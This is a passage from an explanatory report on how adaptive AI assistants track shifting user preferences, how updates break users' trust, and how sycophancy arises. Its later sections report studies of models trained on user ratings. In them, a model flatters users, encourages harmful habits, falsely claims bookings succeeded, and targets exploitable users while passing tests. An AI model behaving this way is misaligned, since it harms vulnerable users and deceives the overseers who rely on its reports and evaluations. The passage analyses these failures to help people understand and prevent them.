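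The designer can correct this by assuming that her preference may have switched between trips, say with a probability of 5 per cent. Before each trip, the recommender then moves its estimate slightly towards even odds:

P(price next time) = 0.95 · P(price) + 0.05 · P(time)

After a user picks the cheap flight ten times, the recommender assigns a probability of about 97 per cent to her caring mainly about price. Two fast choices in a row reduce this to 46 per cent. The recommender can also react to a change that hasn't happened. A user who still cares mainly about price will pick the fast flight on two given consecutive trips 4 per cent of the time, and the recommender may then start suggesting fast flights for no reason she can see. Making an agent forget faster helps it follow real changes sooner but also makes it less steady.

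Experiments with newer systems show similar delays. *PREFER* (2026) describes a program that learns which aspects of a product review matter to a reader. When a simulated reader's preference shifted gradually from one aspect to another, the program adapted with a lag because it received feedback only after each interaction.

Language models also have trouble with changes in preference that the user doesn't state. *HorizonBench* (2026) tested 25 leading models on 4,245 questions about 360 simulated users, each with six months of conversation. In some cases the user mentioned a life event but never named the new preference that followed from it. All 25 models sometimes answered with a preference that the user no longer had. Searching the history for relevant passages made every model less accurate, since the passage about the event may not mention the preference. What the agent shows or tells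 a user can also change her preferences, and a recommender that only tracks her choices would count that change as learning.

### Acting before the goal is clear

A flight recommender can wait for its user to choose, but an agent that shares a task with her may have to start before it knows exactly what she wants. Researchers describe this situation as an assistance game, in which a person and an assistant act in the same world and share one reward, but only the person knows the goal that determines it. Because the assistant's reward depends on that goal and not on the person's approval, it has a reason to find out what she wants and gains nothing by merely seeming helpful.

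In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built an assistance game in a version of Minecraft, the block-building game. The person has a plan of a house, and the assistant has to help build it without seeing the plan. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. The reward is 1 for each block that either of them correctly places or removes, and −1 for each mistake.

An assistant trained with a standard learning algorithm learned to build almost nothing, because most of its early blocks were wrong. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks helped slightly, but Laidlaw and colleagues warned that this could be dangerous because the assistant might learn to keep the person from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

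The researchers' algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates predicting the goal from deciding what to do. It estimates the probability of each type of block at each location, predicts what the person will do next, and searches for a good action. This lets it begin with work that needs little knowledge of the goal, such as digging a foundation where the person has marked the outline. It also learns from corrections. If it builds the walls too high and the person removes a block or two, it removes the rest of the extra blocks.

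In tests with a simulated builder, the assistant built 26 per cent of the house and reduced the builder's actions from 245 to 179. Real participants needed significantly fewer actions with it than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. These participants had an exact plan to copy, so the study didn't test how well the assistant helps someone who is still deciding what to build. It also didn't measure whether people could predict what the assistant would build next.

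### People are less tidy than simulated users

Qiu and colleagues also tested their flight recommenders on choices by 500 real people. Each person rated how much the four features mattered to them, then chose one flight from each of five sets of three. The trained models improved from round to round, and Bayesian teaching worked better than oracle teaching. But every method, including the Bayesian Assistant, was much less accurate than with simulated users.

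One reason is that people chose the flight implied by their own ratings only 60 per cent of the time. Some of the mismatches were probably careless choices, but four ratings may also be too crude to describe what people want. Someone might accept a long flight to save $500 but not to save $50, and ratings on a five-point scale can't express this well.

The models trained with Bayesian teaching predicted real people's choices better than the Bayesian Assistant they had learned from. The Bayesian Assistant rules out every set of preferences that doesn't fit a choice, so one careless choice can permanently rule out the right set. Gemma with Bayesian teaching also did better than the Bayesian Assistant in a separate test where simulated users made random mistakes in 10 to 60 per cent of their choices. A softmax choice model would let an exact program allow for such mistakes, as the example with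 the 80 per cent user does.

The untrained models did surprisingly well with real people at first but didn't improve. Most people prefer cheaper flights, so a model that assumes this is often right without learning anything about the individual. The assumption works less well for people with unusual tastes, who most need a model that learns their preferences.

Simulated users can make an agent look better than it is in other ways too. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 people with 31 language models that played users on the same 165 tasks. The simulated users were too cooperative and too much alike, and they rarely showed realistic frustration or ambiguity. They gave more positive feedback than people did, and agents succeeded more often with them. An operator who tested an agent only on simulated users would therefore overestimate how well it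 will work with people.

In a small study in *MultiSessionCollab* (2026), 19 people each solved problems in three sessions with an ordinary agent and with one that remembered their preferences. They adopted a set of preferences about how the agent should work with them and made sure it complied. With memory, the conversations became shorter from session to session, the agent followed the preferences better, and participants became more confident and more satisfied.

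However, the preferences the agent had learned worked less well than those the participant restated during the session. Memory also helped less when the sessions covered different kinds of problems. The study was small and lasted only three sessions, but it suggests that an agent should let its user restate a preference even when the agent has already inferred one.

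## How people cope when a toolbar or an adviser changes

When an agent changes, the user's mental model of it can go out of date, and the user may lose more from that than they gain from the improvement. Researchers have measured these effects with a toolbar that kept changing its buttons and with an adviser that changed once, halfway through a game.

### Accuracy against predictability

Designers of adaptive software often have to choose between a simple rule that users understand and a learning program that is more accurate but harder to follow. In *Predictability and Accuracy in Adaptive User Interfaces* (2008), Gajos, Everitt and colleagues varied accuracy and predictability separately to see which mattered more. They gave 23 experienced computer users a modified version of Microsoft Word. The screen showed a picture of a button, and the participant had to find that button and click it.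 Every target was in a pop-up menu on the ordinary toolbars. An extra toolbar at the top right held copies of eight buttons, and if the target was among them, the participant could click it there without opening a menu.

At most one button on the extra toolbar changed after each click. In the predictable conditions, the toolbar held the eight buttons that the participant had used most recently, and most participants worked out this rule. In the unpredictable conditions, its contents changed at random, to imitate a learning program too complex to follow. The researchers planned the sequences so that the toolbar held the target button either 50 or 70 per cent of the time. Each participant tried all four combinations, with 60 clicks in each, and rated each combination from 1 to 7.

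| Measure | Random, 50% accurate | Random, 70% accurate | Most recent, 50% accurate | Most recent, 70% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time for the task | 196 s | 176 s | 199 s | 177 s |
| Use of the toolbar when it held the target | 69% | 89% | 73% | 84% |
| "Predictable" | 2.41 | 3.00 | 3.82 | 4.43 |
| "In control" | 3.19 | 4.27 | 4.41 | 5.05 |
| "Frustrating" | 4.23 | 2.55 | 3.50 | 2.73 |
| "Efficient" | 2.59 | 3.95 | 3.18 | 4.59 |

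Higher accuracy saved about 20 seconds, or a tenth of the time. Predictability had no significant effect on speed or on how often people used the toolbar. Accuracy and predictability each made participants feel more in control and more satisfied overall. Participants found the random toolbar with 70 per cent accuracy more useful and less frustrating than the predictable one with 50 per cent, and they worked faster with it. Gajos and colleagues had expected predictability to matter more for satisfaction and use.

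Predictability did help people decide where to look. The researchers tracked the eyes of 16 participants in some extra trials. Participants looked at the toolbar first and failed to find the target there 41 per cent of the time when the toolbar was random, and 34 per cent when it was predictable. These trials were few, and the saving was evidently too small to affect the total time. Participants also tended to assume that the random toolbar was trying to guess what they needed, so people may form a mental model of a program's behaviour even when there is no pattern to learn.

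A real learning program with 70 per cent accuracy would probably show some pattern, so the random toolbar was a severe test. The result therefore supports using a less predictable program if it is much more accurate. But the accuracy gap was 20 percentage points, and Gajos and colleagues didn't find out how small a gain would still be worth the loss of predictability. They concluded that better accuracy can't fully make up for worse predictability, or the reverse, because the two affect different parts of users' satisfaction.

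Mistakes also did little harm in this experiment, because the participant could see at a glance whether the toolbar held the target, and the ordinary menus never changed. Microsoft's Smart Menus were more disruptive because they hid options from the menus themselves. A person who takes advice from a program often can't see that the advice is wrong until she has acted on it, so she needs to know in advance when to trust it.

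### An adviser that changes halfway through a game

In *Updates in Human-AI Teams* and a shorter paper, *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied what happens to this trust when the program changes. They built an online game in which a player and an adviser called Marvin decide whether objects are defective. The player can see each object's shape, colour and size, but these don't reveal whether it is defective. She can accept Marvin's answer or choose "compute", which always gives the right answer but earns nothing. Accepting a correct answer earns $0.04, and accepting a wrong one costs $0.16.

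Marvin is right 80 per cent of the time at first. A player who always accepts its answer earns 0.8 × 0.04 − 0.2 × 0.16 = 0 on average, the same as one who always computes. To earn anything, she has to learn when Marvin makes mistakes. For example, Marvin might be wrong about every blue square and right about everything else. A player who knows this computes for blue squares and accepts the rest. By Horvitz's threshold, she should accept Marvin's answer for any kind of object it gets right more than 80 per cent of the time.

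After 75 of the 150 rounds, an update made Marvin 85 per cent accurate. For some players, the update introduced no new errors. Marvin might still be wrong about small blue squares, for example, but now be right about large ones. For others, Marvin started making mistakes on objects it had previously judged correctly. Compared with players whose adviser never changed, players did better if the update introduced no new errors and worse if it did, even though Marvin was more accurate than before.

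The payoffs explain why the update could be so harmful. Suppose Marvin was at first wrong about 20 blue squares in every 100 objects. A player who knew this accepted its other 80 answers and earned 80 × $0.04 = $3.20 per 100 rounds. If the update leaves Marvin wrong about only the 15 small blue squares, she still earns $3.20 by playing as before, and $3.40 once she notices that its answers on the large ones are now right. But suppose the update makes Marvin right about all blue squares and wrong about 15 red circles. If she plays as before, she accepts 65 right answers and 15 wrong ones. She gains 65 × $0.04 = $2.60 and loses 15 × $0.16 = $2.40, which leaves her with $0.20.

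The size of the loss depends on how much a mistake costs. If a wrong answer cost $0.04 instead of $0.16, the same player would still earn $2.00. The new pattern of errors was also more complicated than the old one, since it depended on three features instead of two. Bansal and colleagues found that players learned simpler patterns more easily, so some of the shortfall may come from the harder pattern rather than the change itself. Players adapted, and their results levelled off again.

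The researchers made the game artificial so that no player could be an expert at it, but they had real decisions in mind. In their example, a program predicts which patients will have to return to hospital, and an update raises its accuracy from 95 to 98 per cent. But the new version makes its errors on elderly patients, for whom a doctor had learned to rely on its predictions.

### Counting new errors

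Software engineers call an update "backward compatible" if it still works with older programs. Bansal and colleagues applied the idea to what a user has learned. An update is compatible with her mental model if the new version is right in every case where she trusted the old version and the old version was right. An operator with thousands of users can't find out which cases each of them trusts, so the researchers also defined a score that covers all the cases the old version got right:

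C = (cases that both versions get right) / (cases that the old version gets right)

Suppose that in 100 cases, the old version gets 80 right, the new version gets 85 right, and both get the same 72 right. The score is the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right, or 72/80 = 0.90. The new version corrects 13 of the old version's 20 errors but makes 8 new ones, which researchers call negative flips.

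The negative flip rate in this example is 8 per cent as a share of all cases and 10 per cent as a share of the cases the old version got right. The second figure is always 1 minus the compatibility score. The two rates differ more when the old version was often wrong. Papers use both definitions, so readers have to check which one a paper uses before comparing its figures with another's.

The number of negative flips can't be worked out from the two accuracy figures alone. If the old program gets 80 cases out of 100 right and the new one gets 85, there could be anywhere from 0 to 15. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) showed in *Positive-Congruent Training* that negative flips occur even without any real change to a program. They compared two image-recognition networks with the same design and training data but different random starting weights. Both identified 78.3 per cent of the test images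 correctly, but they differed on 10.4 per cent of the images. If about half of these differences are negative flips, replacing one network with the other introduces new errors on about 5 per cent of images without improving overall accuracy.

For the same reason, retraining on more data can produce low compatibility. Bansal and colleagues trained classifiers, which are programs that sort cases into groups, on 200 examples and then trained new ones on 5,000. The three tasks were predicting whether a patient would die in hospital, whether a convict would reoffend, and whether a borrower would fail to repay. They used two kinds of classifier for each task, and the six compatibility scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.76.

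The score of 0.40 was for predicting deaths with a simple statistical method. The new classifier got wrong 60 per cent of the cases the old one had got right, even though the researchers' measure of accuracy rose from 0.68 to 0.77. That measure is the probability that a classifier gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived. Unlike the compatibility score, it doesn't depend on the cut-off for predicting a death. If two classifiers both make the right yes-or-no prediction more than 62.5 per cent of the time, their compatibility score must be above 0.40. So this result is probably an extreme case, but the other five scores were low too.

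### Training that penalises new errors

An ordinary training program ignores the old version's answers, so it has no reason to prefer an update with few new errors. Bansal and colleagues added a term that gives it one. Training normally tries to reduce a loss L, which is large when the model gives a low probability to the correct answer. The new loss is

L_c = L + λ · D

where D equals L in cases that the old version got right and 0 in all others. The developer chooses λ. Suppose the new model gives the correct answer a probability of 60 per cent. The ordinary loss is −ln 0.6, or about 0.51. If λ is 1 and the old version got this case right, the loss doubles to 1.02, so training tries harder to avoid an error there.

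This can make the new model less accurate overall. A model that can't fit every case will get some wrong, and a high λ shifts its errors toward cases that the old version also got wrong. In the tests on deaths, reoffending and loans, the developer could at first make an update considerably more compatible with little loss of accuracy, but further gains in compatibility reduced accuracy more.

How much accuracy to give up depends partly on how long people will use the new version. Suppose the player in the game trusts Marvin in exactly the 80 cases out of 100 that the old version got right. The developer can release version A, which gets 85 cases right but makes 8 new errors, or version B, which gets 83 right and makes 2 new errors. Before she learns the new pattern, she earns 72 × $0.04 − 8 × $0.16 = $1.60 per 100 rounds with A and 78 × $0.04 − 2 × $0.16 = $2.80 with B. Once she knows the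 pattern perfectly, she earns $3.40 with A and $3.32 with B.

If it takes her 100 rounds to learn either pattern, A starts $1.20 behind and then gains $0.08 per 100 rounds, so it needs another 1,500 rounds to catch up. A developer who releases a new version every few hundred rounds should therefore choose B. But someone who joins after the update has no habits from the old version and would do better with A from the start, provided she learns its errors as quickly as B's.

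Yan and colleagues found that giving extra weight to the cases the old version got right isn't always enough. They retrained image-recognition networks in several ways and tested them on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of plants and animals. They counted negative flips as a share of all images.

| Training of the new network | ImageNet: negative flips | ImageNet: all errors | iNaturalist: negative flips | iNaturalist: all errors |
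|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6.4% | 30.3% | 7.8% | 41.1% |
| Extra weight on cases the old network got right | 5.7% | 29.3% | 11.1% | 45.5% |
| Focal distillation | 2.4% | 30.5% | 2.7% | 41.8% |
| Groups of networks | 1.7% | 26.0% | 2.0% | 35.4% |

The second row uses Bansal and colleagues' formula, which helped slightly on ImageNet but made the results worse on iNaturalist. Yan and colleagues explained that it was hard to choose a weight large enough to matter without making the network memorise its training examples. They instead proposed focal distillation, which trains the new network to produce outputs similar to the old one's, especially for images the old network got right. It cut negative flips by almost two thirds in both tests but slightly increased the total number of errors.

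In the last row, Yan and colleagues averaged the outputs of many networks in both the old version and the new, which partly cancels out chance differences between individual networks. This gave the best results, but a group had about sixteen times as many weights as a single network, so it takes much more computation to run.

Bansal and colleagues had also tried training the new model to imitate the old one, but in their tests this worked less well than penalising new errors, probably because their old classifiers had learned from only 200 examples and gave unreliable probabilities. Yan and colleagues' old networks were more worth imitating because they were about as accurate as the new ones. A developer should probably try both methods on the actual task before choosing.

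These methods treat all users alike. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (Martinez, Gal and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a doctor who specialises in moles on the face. An update to the program she uses raises its accuracy on moles overall from 70 to 90 per cent, but lowers its accuracy on facial moles to 60 per cent. She may lose trust in the program, or fail to notice the change and follow worse advice. Martinez and colleagues trained a separate update for each user, giving more weight to the kinds of cases in that user's history.

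Personal updates improved the trade-off between compatibility and accuracy by about 20 per cent on average. In a test on ten students' answers to exercises, results improved for seven students, in one case by more than 300 per cent, and worsened for the other three by up to 6 per cent. The method assumes that a user's future cases will resemble her past ones. It also leaves the operator with a different model to test for each user, a problem that Qiu and colleagues' flight recommender avoided.

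### Updates to language models

Developers often adapt a general language model to one task by training an adapter, a small set of additional weights. When they replace the general model, they have to train a new adapter too. In *MUSCLE*, Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) checked such replacements for negative flips, which are questions the old version got right and the new version got wrong. When they replaced Llama 1 with Llama 2, two early open models from Meta, accuracy on a multiple-choice language test rose only from 72.7 to 72.9 per cent, and 10.3 per cent of all the questions were negative flips.

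To reduce these errors, the researchers trained the new adapter further on the same task. For each word or part of a word, they checked whether the adapter being trained predicted it correctly. If it did, training pulled its output towards that of the ordinary new version, and if not, towards that of the old one. This cut negative flips by about 40 per cent, to 6.1 per cent of questions, and raised accuracy to 79.5 per cent. Higher accuracy explains some of the reduction, since a model that makes fewer errors overall will usually make fewer new ones. But total errors fell by only about a quarter, so the method also specifically preserved answers the old version got right.

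The compatibility adapter worked much less well when the old version was weak. Phi 1, a small model from Microsoft, solved only 3.4 per cent of a set of school maths problems. Its successor solved 30.0 per cent after ordinary training but only 27.0 per cent with the adapter, which reduced negative flips by 2 per cent. The old model had few correct answers to preserve, and imitating its wrong answers probably did harm.

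Echterhoff and colleagues also argued for consistency when both versions are wrong. Suppose an assistant always writes dates with the month first, and its user has learned to swap the numbers. If a new version sometimes puts the year first, it is no less accurate, but the user's correction no longer works. The usual count of negative flips doesn't include this change because the old answer was wrong too, so the researchers added a measure that also counts changes from one wrong answer to another. They tested only models, so they didn't measure how much such changes bother users.

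### Predicting which answers will get worse

If an operator could tell in advance which answers an update was likely to make worse, it could send those questions to a person or to the old version. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked for a way to do this by studying five updates to open language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. For three of their six tests, the table shows the percentage of questions the old version answered correctly that the new version got wrong, with the change in overall accuracy in brackets.

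| Update | Multiple-choice questions | School maths | Short programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3 | 29.3% (+2.1 points) | 2.6% (+3.1) | 13.5% (+2.8) |
| Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 | 29.1% (−0.6) | 8.1% (+4.8) | 10.1% (+2.2) |
| Mistral 0.2 to Mistral 0.3 | 28.3% (+1.8) | 23.6% (+12.7) | 14.0% (+9.4) |
| Qwen 2 to Qwen 2.5 | 27.4% (+8.2) | 4.2% (+9.2) | 11.7% (+8.5) |
| Gemma 1.1 to Gemma 2 | 24.7% (+14.2) | 4.9% (+35.6) | 12.9% (+15.0) |

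Even the Gemma update, which raised the model's score on the multiple-choice test by 14 points, lost about a quarter of the earlier correct answers. These percentages use the narrower definition. For Qwen 3, the 29.3 per cent is 365 of the 1,245 questions that the old version got right, but only 12.2 per cent of all 3,000 questions. The models had to answer without reasoning first, and some of the old correct answers may have been lucky guesses. Larger models that reason before answering may lose fewer, but Sheng and Lu didn't test any.

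The simplest warning sign is low confidence, meaning the model gives its own answer a low probability. Another is likelihood drift, which is how much higher a probability the new version gives its answer than the old version does. Sheng and Lu tested how often each sign ranked a negative flip as riskier than an answer that stayed correct. A sign no better than chance would do so 50 per cent of the time.

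The new version's confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions, where it ranked the pair correctly 82 to 85 per cent of the time. It was usually enough for school maths too. On harder maths and on programming, likelihood drift and similar comparisons between the versions often added useful information, perhaps because a model can write a program confidently and still make one mistake that breaks it. No sign was best for every task or every update, and combining several rarely worked better than using the best one.

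These results assume that the operator knows which questions the old version got right, which it doesn't in ordinary use. Without that knowledge, confidence ranked multiple-choice questions correctly only 59 to 63 per cent of the time. The operator could run both versions and compare their answers, but a different answer can be an improvement. In the example with 100 cases, the versions disagree in at least 21, and the new version is right in 13 of those. An operator who used the old answer whenever the versions disagreed would lose all the benefits of the update.

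Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10 per cent of questions back to the old version. In three trials, comparisons between the versions caught 27 to 31 per cent of the negative flips. Overall accuracy fell by 0.3 points in one trial, stayed the same in another and rose by 1.8 points in the third, though that rise amounted to only about three problems on a small programming test. The researchers chose the warning signs after seeing the results, so an operator who had to choose them beforehand might do worse.

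On multiple-choice questions, updates mostly affected answers that the old version was unsure of, so a user's mental model would still largely hold for easy questions. This was much less true for maths and programming. An operator therefore can't assume that an update is safe for tasks the old version handled confidently, and has to test those tasks again.

### Limiting disruption in practice

Microsoft advises designers to "limit disruptive changes when updating and adapting the AI system's behaviors". It also advises them to personalise a system by learning from users' actions and to let users give feedback. A designer who follows all this advice will build a system that keeps changing. Microsoft gives no numerical threshold for disruption, so the designer has to decide which changes are too disruptive.

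A toolbar's designer can limit where changes happen. The toolbar in the 2008 experiment put copies of buttons in a clearly marked area and left the originals in place, so participants who ignored the copies could still use the menus they knew. Ten of the 23 participants wanted the copies closer to the original buttons, where they would be easier to notice, but copies placed there may also be harder to ignore.

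An adviser has no equivalent of the fixed menu unless the operator keeps the old version available. The operator can instead limit new errors in the kinds of cases that users no longer check. The user of the mail assistant described earlier had stopped checking invoices because the old version never misfiled one. A limit on negative flips across all her mail could still allow many errors on invoices, so invoices would need a separate limit.

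Testing such a limit takes many invoices. If the new version files ten invoices correctly, its true error rate could still be as high as 26 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. It would have to file about a hundred in a row correctly to show that the rate is below 3 per cent. A user may not have that many on record, so the operator may have to test on other people's invoices, which may look different from hers.

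Telling users what has changed can help too, but Bansal and colleagues warned that frequent updates would take up too much of an expert's time, and that the changes are often too complicated to summarise. A program can also show a confidence score with each answer, so the user knows when to check. This works only if the scores match the program's accuracy, and for many classifiers they don't.

An operator who measures only accuracy will also miss changes in how an assistant treats people, such as the flattery that ChatGPT users complained about in 2025.

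## The ChatGPT update that was withdrawn for flattery

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a language model used in its chat assistant, ChatGPT, to make the model's default personality feel more intuitive. Instead, the new version flattered people and agreed with them too readily, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes a sycophantic model as one that tailors its answers to please the people judging them rather than to improve the answers.

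OpenAI published two posts about the episode. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was a short apology to the 500 million people then using ChatGPT each week. In the second and more detailed post, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI reported that the model had also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. This was a safety concern because many people had begun asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

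OpenAI released the update over Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April. It monitored early use for two days, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. This quickly removed much of the problem, but the new behaviour was in the model's weights, so on Monday 28 April OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

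### How a mixture of rewards can tip

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, with a set of reward signals that rate each response on criteria such as correctness, safety and whether users like it. The relative weights of these signals shape how the model behaves.

The April update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of memory, and an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's "early assessment" was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. This explanation is plausible, but outsiders can't confirm it because OpenAI's post doesn't give the reward weights or describe an experiment that removed the changes one by one.

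For example, a user might write that she will quit her job tomorrow to sell candles. An honest reply would ask about her savings instead of flattering her by praising her courage.

| Reply | Main signal | Thumbs | Total with weights 0.8 and 0.2 | Total with weights 0.6 and 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.72 |

Training makes the honest reply more likely with the first pair of weights and the flattering reply more likely with the second, although each reply's scores stay the same. Training starts to favor the flattering reply when the weight on thumbs rises above one third.

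This also explains how changes that pass their tests individually can fail when combined. OpenAI often tests many small adjustments independently before combining them in one model. Suppose thumbs ratings start with a weight of 0.2 and each of three changes adds 0.05. With any one change, the honest reply scores higher than the flattering one, by 0.725 to 0.675, and it still scores higher with any two. With all three, the weight is 0.35 and the flattering reply scores higher, by 0.705 to 0.695. A change to memory or training data wouldn't alter a weight so directly, but it could favour agreeable replies in other ways.

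Commenting on the second post in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) was surprised that OpenAI had apparently never used thumbs data like this before, since it had been collecting the data for years. But the first post says that OpenAI teaches its models with signals such as thumbs ratings, as though this were normal practice. The April signal may therefore have been new only in its form or its weight, and the two posts don't make clear which.

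### Why the tests passed it

Before a release, OpenAI runs safety tests and automated tests of skills such as maths, coding and chat. At the time, the safety tests that could block a launch mainly covered direct harm by malicious users, rather than ordinary conversations such as someone asking whether to quit her job. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its published rules for model behaviour discouraged it, but no test in the release process measured it.

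OpenAI then ran A/B tests, in which a small number of users tried the new model, and compared thumbs ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and patterns of use. The results were good, but they were weak evidence because OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs ratings. The insulin algorithm described earlier guarded against lucky results by testing a policy on records that the search hadn't used. Testing a model on new users gives similar protection against luck but doesn't protect against a bad measure, because a thumbs-up for praising an impulsive plan counts as much as one for fixing a spreadsheet.

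*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) provides good evidence that people rate sycophantic advice highly. In its experiments on advice about personal conflicts, participants rated a sycophantic model's answers as better than a non-sycophantic model's, trusted it more and were more likely to say they would use it again. They also became less willing to repair the conflict, perhaps because the sycophantic model was less likely to mention the other person's point of view. An A/B test of the two models would have favoured the sycophantic one despite this effect.

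Ratings from ordinary use show a similar pattern. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined feedback from users of Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat assistant. A small share of conversations had a moderate or severe potential to disempower the user in a way she might later regret. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up at an above-average rate. The researchers acknowledged that the users might simply have wanted to defer to the assistant.

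OpenAI's staff came closest to catching the problem. Experts at the company spend time talking to each new model, in what it calls "vibe checks", and some of them said that this one felt slightly off. They were mostly worried about its tone and style, and nobody named sycophancy. Because the test results were good, OpenAI released the update despite these concerns, which it later called the wrong decision. Willison thought the biggest mistake was trusting the tests over the experts.

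That judgement is easier to make in hindsight. An operator that cancelled an update whenever a few testers had vague doubts might cancel many good ones, and OpenAI didn't report how often such doubts had proved right. But a vague doubt is a good reason to run another test. Once the experts had complained about tone, OpenAI could have checked whether the model still disagreed with users who were wrong.

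In its first post, OpenAI also blamed its having focused too much on short-term feedback. Praise may be pleasant on the first day and irritating after a week, much as Clippy's tips became less useful with repetition. OpenAI expected the update to be subtle and didn't announce it in advance, so users who asked the new version for advice still assumed it would behave like the old one.

### Models trained only on simulated ratings

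OpenAI changed several things at once in the April update, so we can't tell from it what effect user ratings have by themselves. An earlier experiment comes closer to isolating that effect. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 8B on ratings from simulated users.

In each round, the model answered users played by another language model, which rated the replies from 1 to 10. The top sixteenth of conversations counted as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down. Training made the model more likely to give replies like those in the first group and less likely to give replies like those in the second. The updated model then began a new round. The researchers continued until the ratings levelled off. They tested the checkpoint (a saved version of the model) with the highest ratings, since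 a developer would probably release that one.

The training used about 128,000 opening prompts in four settings, where users talked about a personal problem such as gambling, asked for help with a booking, wanted advice on trying something risky, or raised a political question. The original model had already had safety training and behaved well in almost all cases. Within a few rounds of the new training, it learned to encourage users' addictions and to agree with extreme political opinions.

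In the booking setting, the booking tool always failed and users disliked hearing about the error. The model learned to claim it had made the booking, or to suggest the trip was a bad idea anyway. This is reward hacking, which means earning a high reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose.

Not everyone rewards harmful encouragement, so Williams and colleagues repeated the experiment on personal problems with a mixture of users. Some were "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could win their approval, and the others preferred sound advice. Even when only 2 per cent of users were gameable, the model learned to give them harmful encouragement and to treat everyone else properly. It identified the gameable users from stored notes about their character.

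The model learned to single out gameable users even when the notes didn't describe a weakness. In one version, the only difference between the groups was that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue, and the model learned the harmful behaviour faster than before. In another, both groups began with identical prompts, so the model had to work out from the conversation which kind of user it had. It behaved harmfully in 75 per cent of conversations with gameable users and 20 per cent of those with others.

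Horvitz's threshold helps to explain this pattern if we replace the user's utility with ratings. Suppose gameable users rate harmful encouragement 9 and sound advice 5, while other users rate them 2 and 8. Encouragement scores 4 points higher than sound advice with a gameable user and 6 points lower with anyone else, so it gets a higher average rating if the probability that the user is gameable is above 6/(6 + 4), or 60 per cent. Training on ratings can therefore reward a model for inferring what kind of person it is serving, the same skill that made the flight recommender useful.

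Ordinary tests often failed to detect the change. Williams and colleagues ran two standard sycophancy tests and one for toxic language, and the trained models often scored no worse than the original. When 2 per cent of users were gameable, the scores did not differ. A likely reason is that the test prompts lacked the cues that set off the harmful behaviour.

The researchers tried two remedies. Adding safety examples to the training had little effect on the harm, even when they made up 75 per cent of the data, but it improved the model's test scores, which could give an operator false confidence. The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking setting the model stopped lying about bookings and learned to talk users out of them instead, which is harder to detect.

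Similar behaviour appeared in Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion weights, so it wasn't limited to Llama. But no real users took part, and some settings were artificial, such as the booking tool that never worked. Ratings were also the main influence on training, whereas OpenAI combined them with other signals. The experiment shows that training on ratings can produce targeted harm, but not how common that harm would be in a commercial product.

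### Agreement that depends on what the model knows about its user

A model can also become more sycophantic without further training when it receives information about the person it is talking to. OpenAI said it had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, using real conversations from 38 US students who used a chatbot for two weeks in place of their usual one and sent an average of 90 queries each.

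The researchers then gave five models ten requests for advice, based on posts to an internet forum whose readers had decided that the poster was in the wrong. A reply counted as sycophantic if it didn't hint that the user had done anything wrong. GPT-4o judged the replies and agreed with the majority of three human judges 81.5 per cent of the time. Each model answered without context, with a student's past conversations, and with a memory profile, a summary of facts drawn from those conversations.

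| Model | Sycophantic replies without context | Change with past conversations | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | Not significant |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |

The changes are estimates adjusted for the students' gender and politics, so adding them to the first column gives only a rough rate, which for Gemini would be about 75 per cent. Part of the effect may have nothing to do with the user, because Gemini became 9 points more sycophantic, and Llama 15 points, after unrelated conversations that contained no information about the student.

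The short profile had a larger effect on three of the models than the conversations it summarised. One possible reason is that the profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) varied the instruction and the stored information separately, and both made a difference. On science questions, models were 2.38 times as sycophantic with extracted memories as with the chat history, while the instruction alone accounted for a factor of 1.84. On moral questions, the factors were 1.55 and 1.31.

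On average, replacing the extracted memories with a summary of the chat reduced sycophancy, whatever the summary's length. An operator may therefore be able to keep memory and reduce flattery by changing how it stores what users have said. But Jain and colleagues found such large differences between models that an operator would need to repeat the test after switching to a new one.

Memory makes sycophancy harder for a user to foresee. A model that disagreed with her bad idea in her first week may agree with it a month later, even though its weights haven't changed. The operator's tests won't reveal this if they all start with an empty memory.

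### Changing what the user wants

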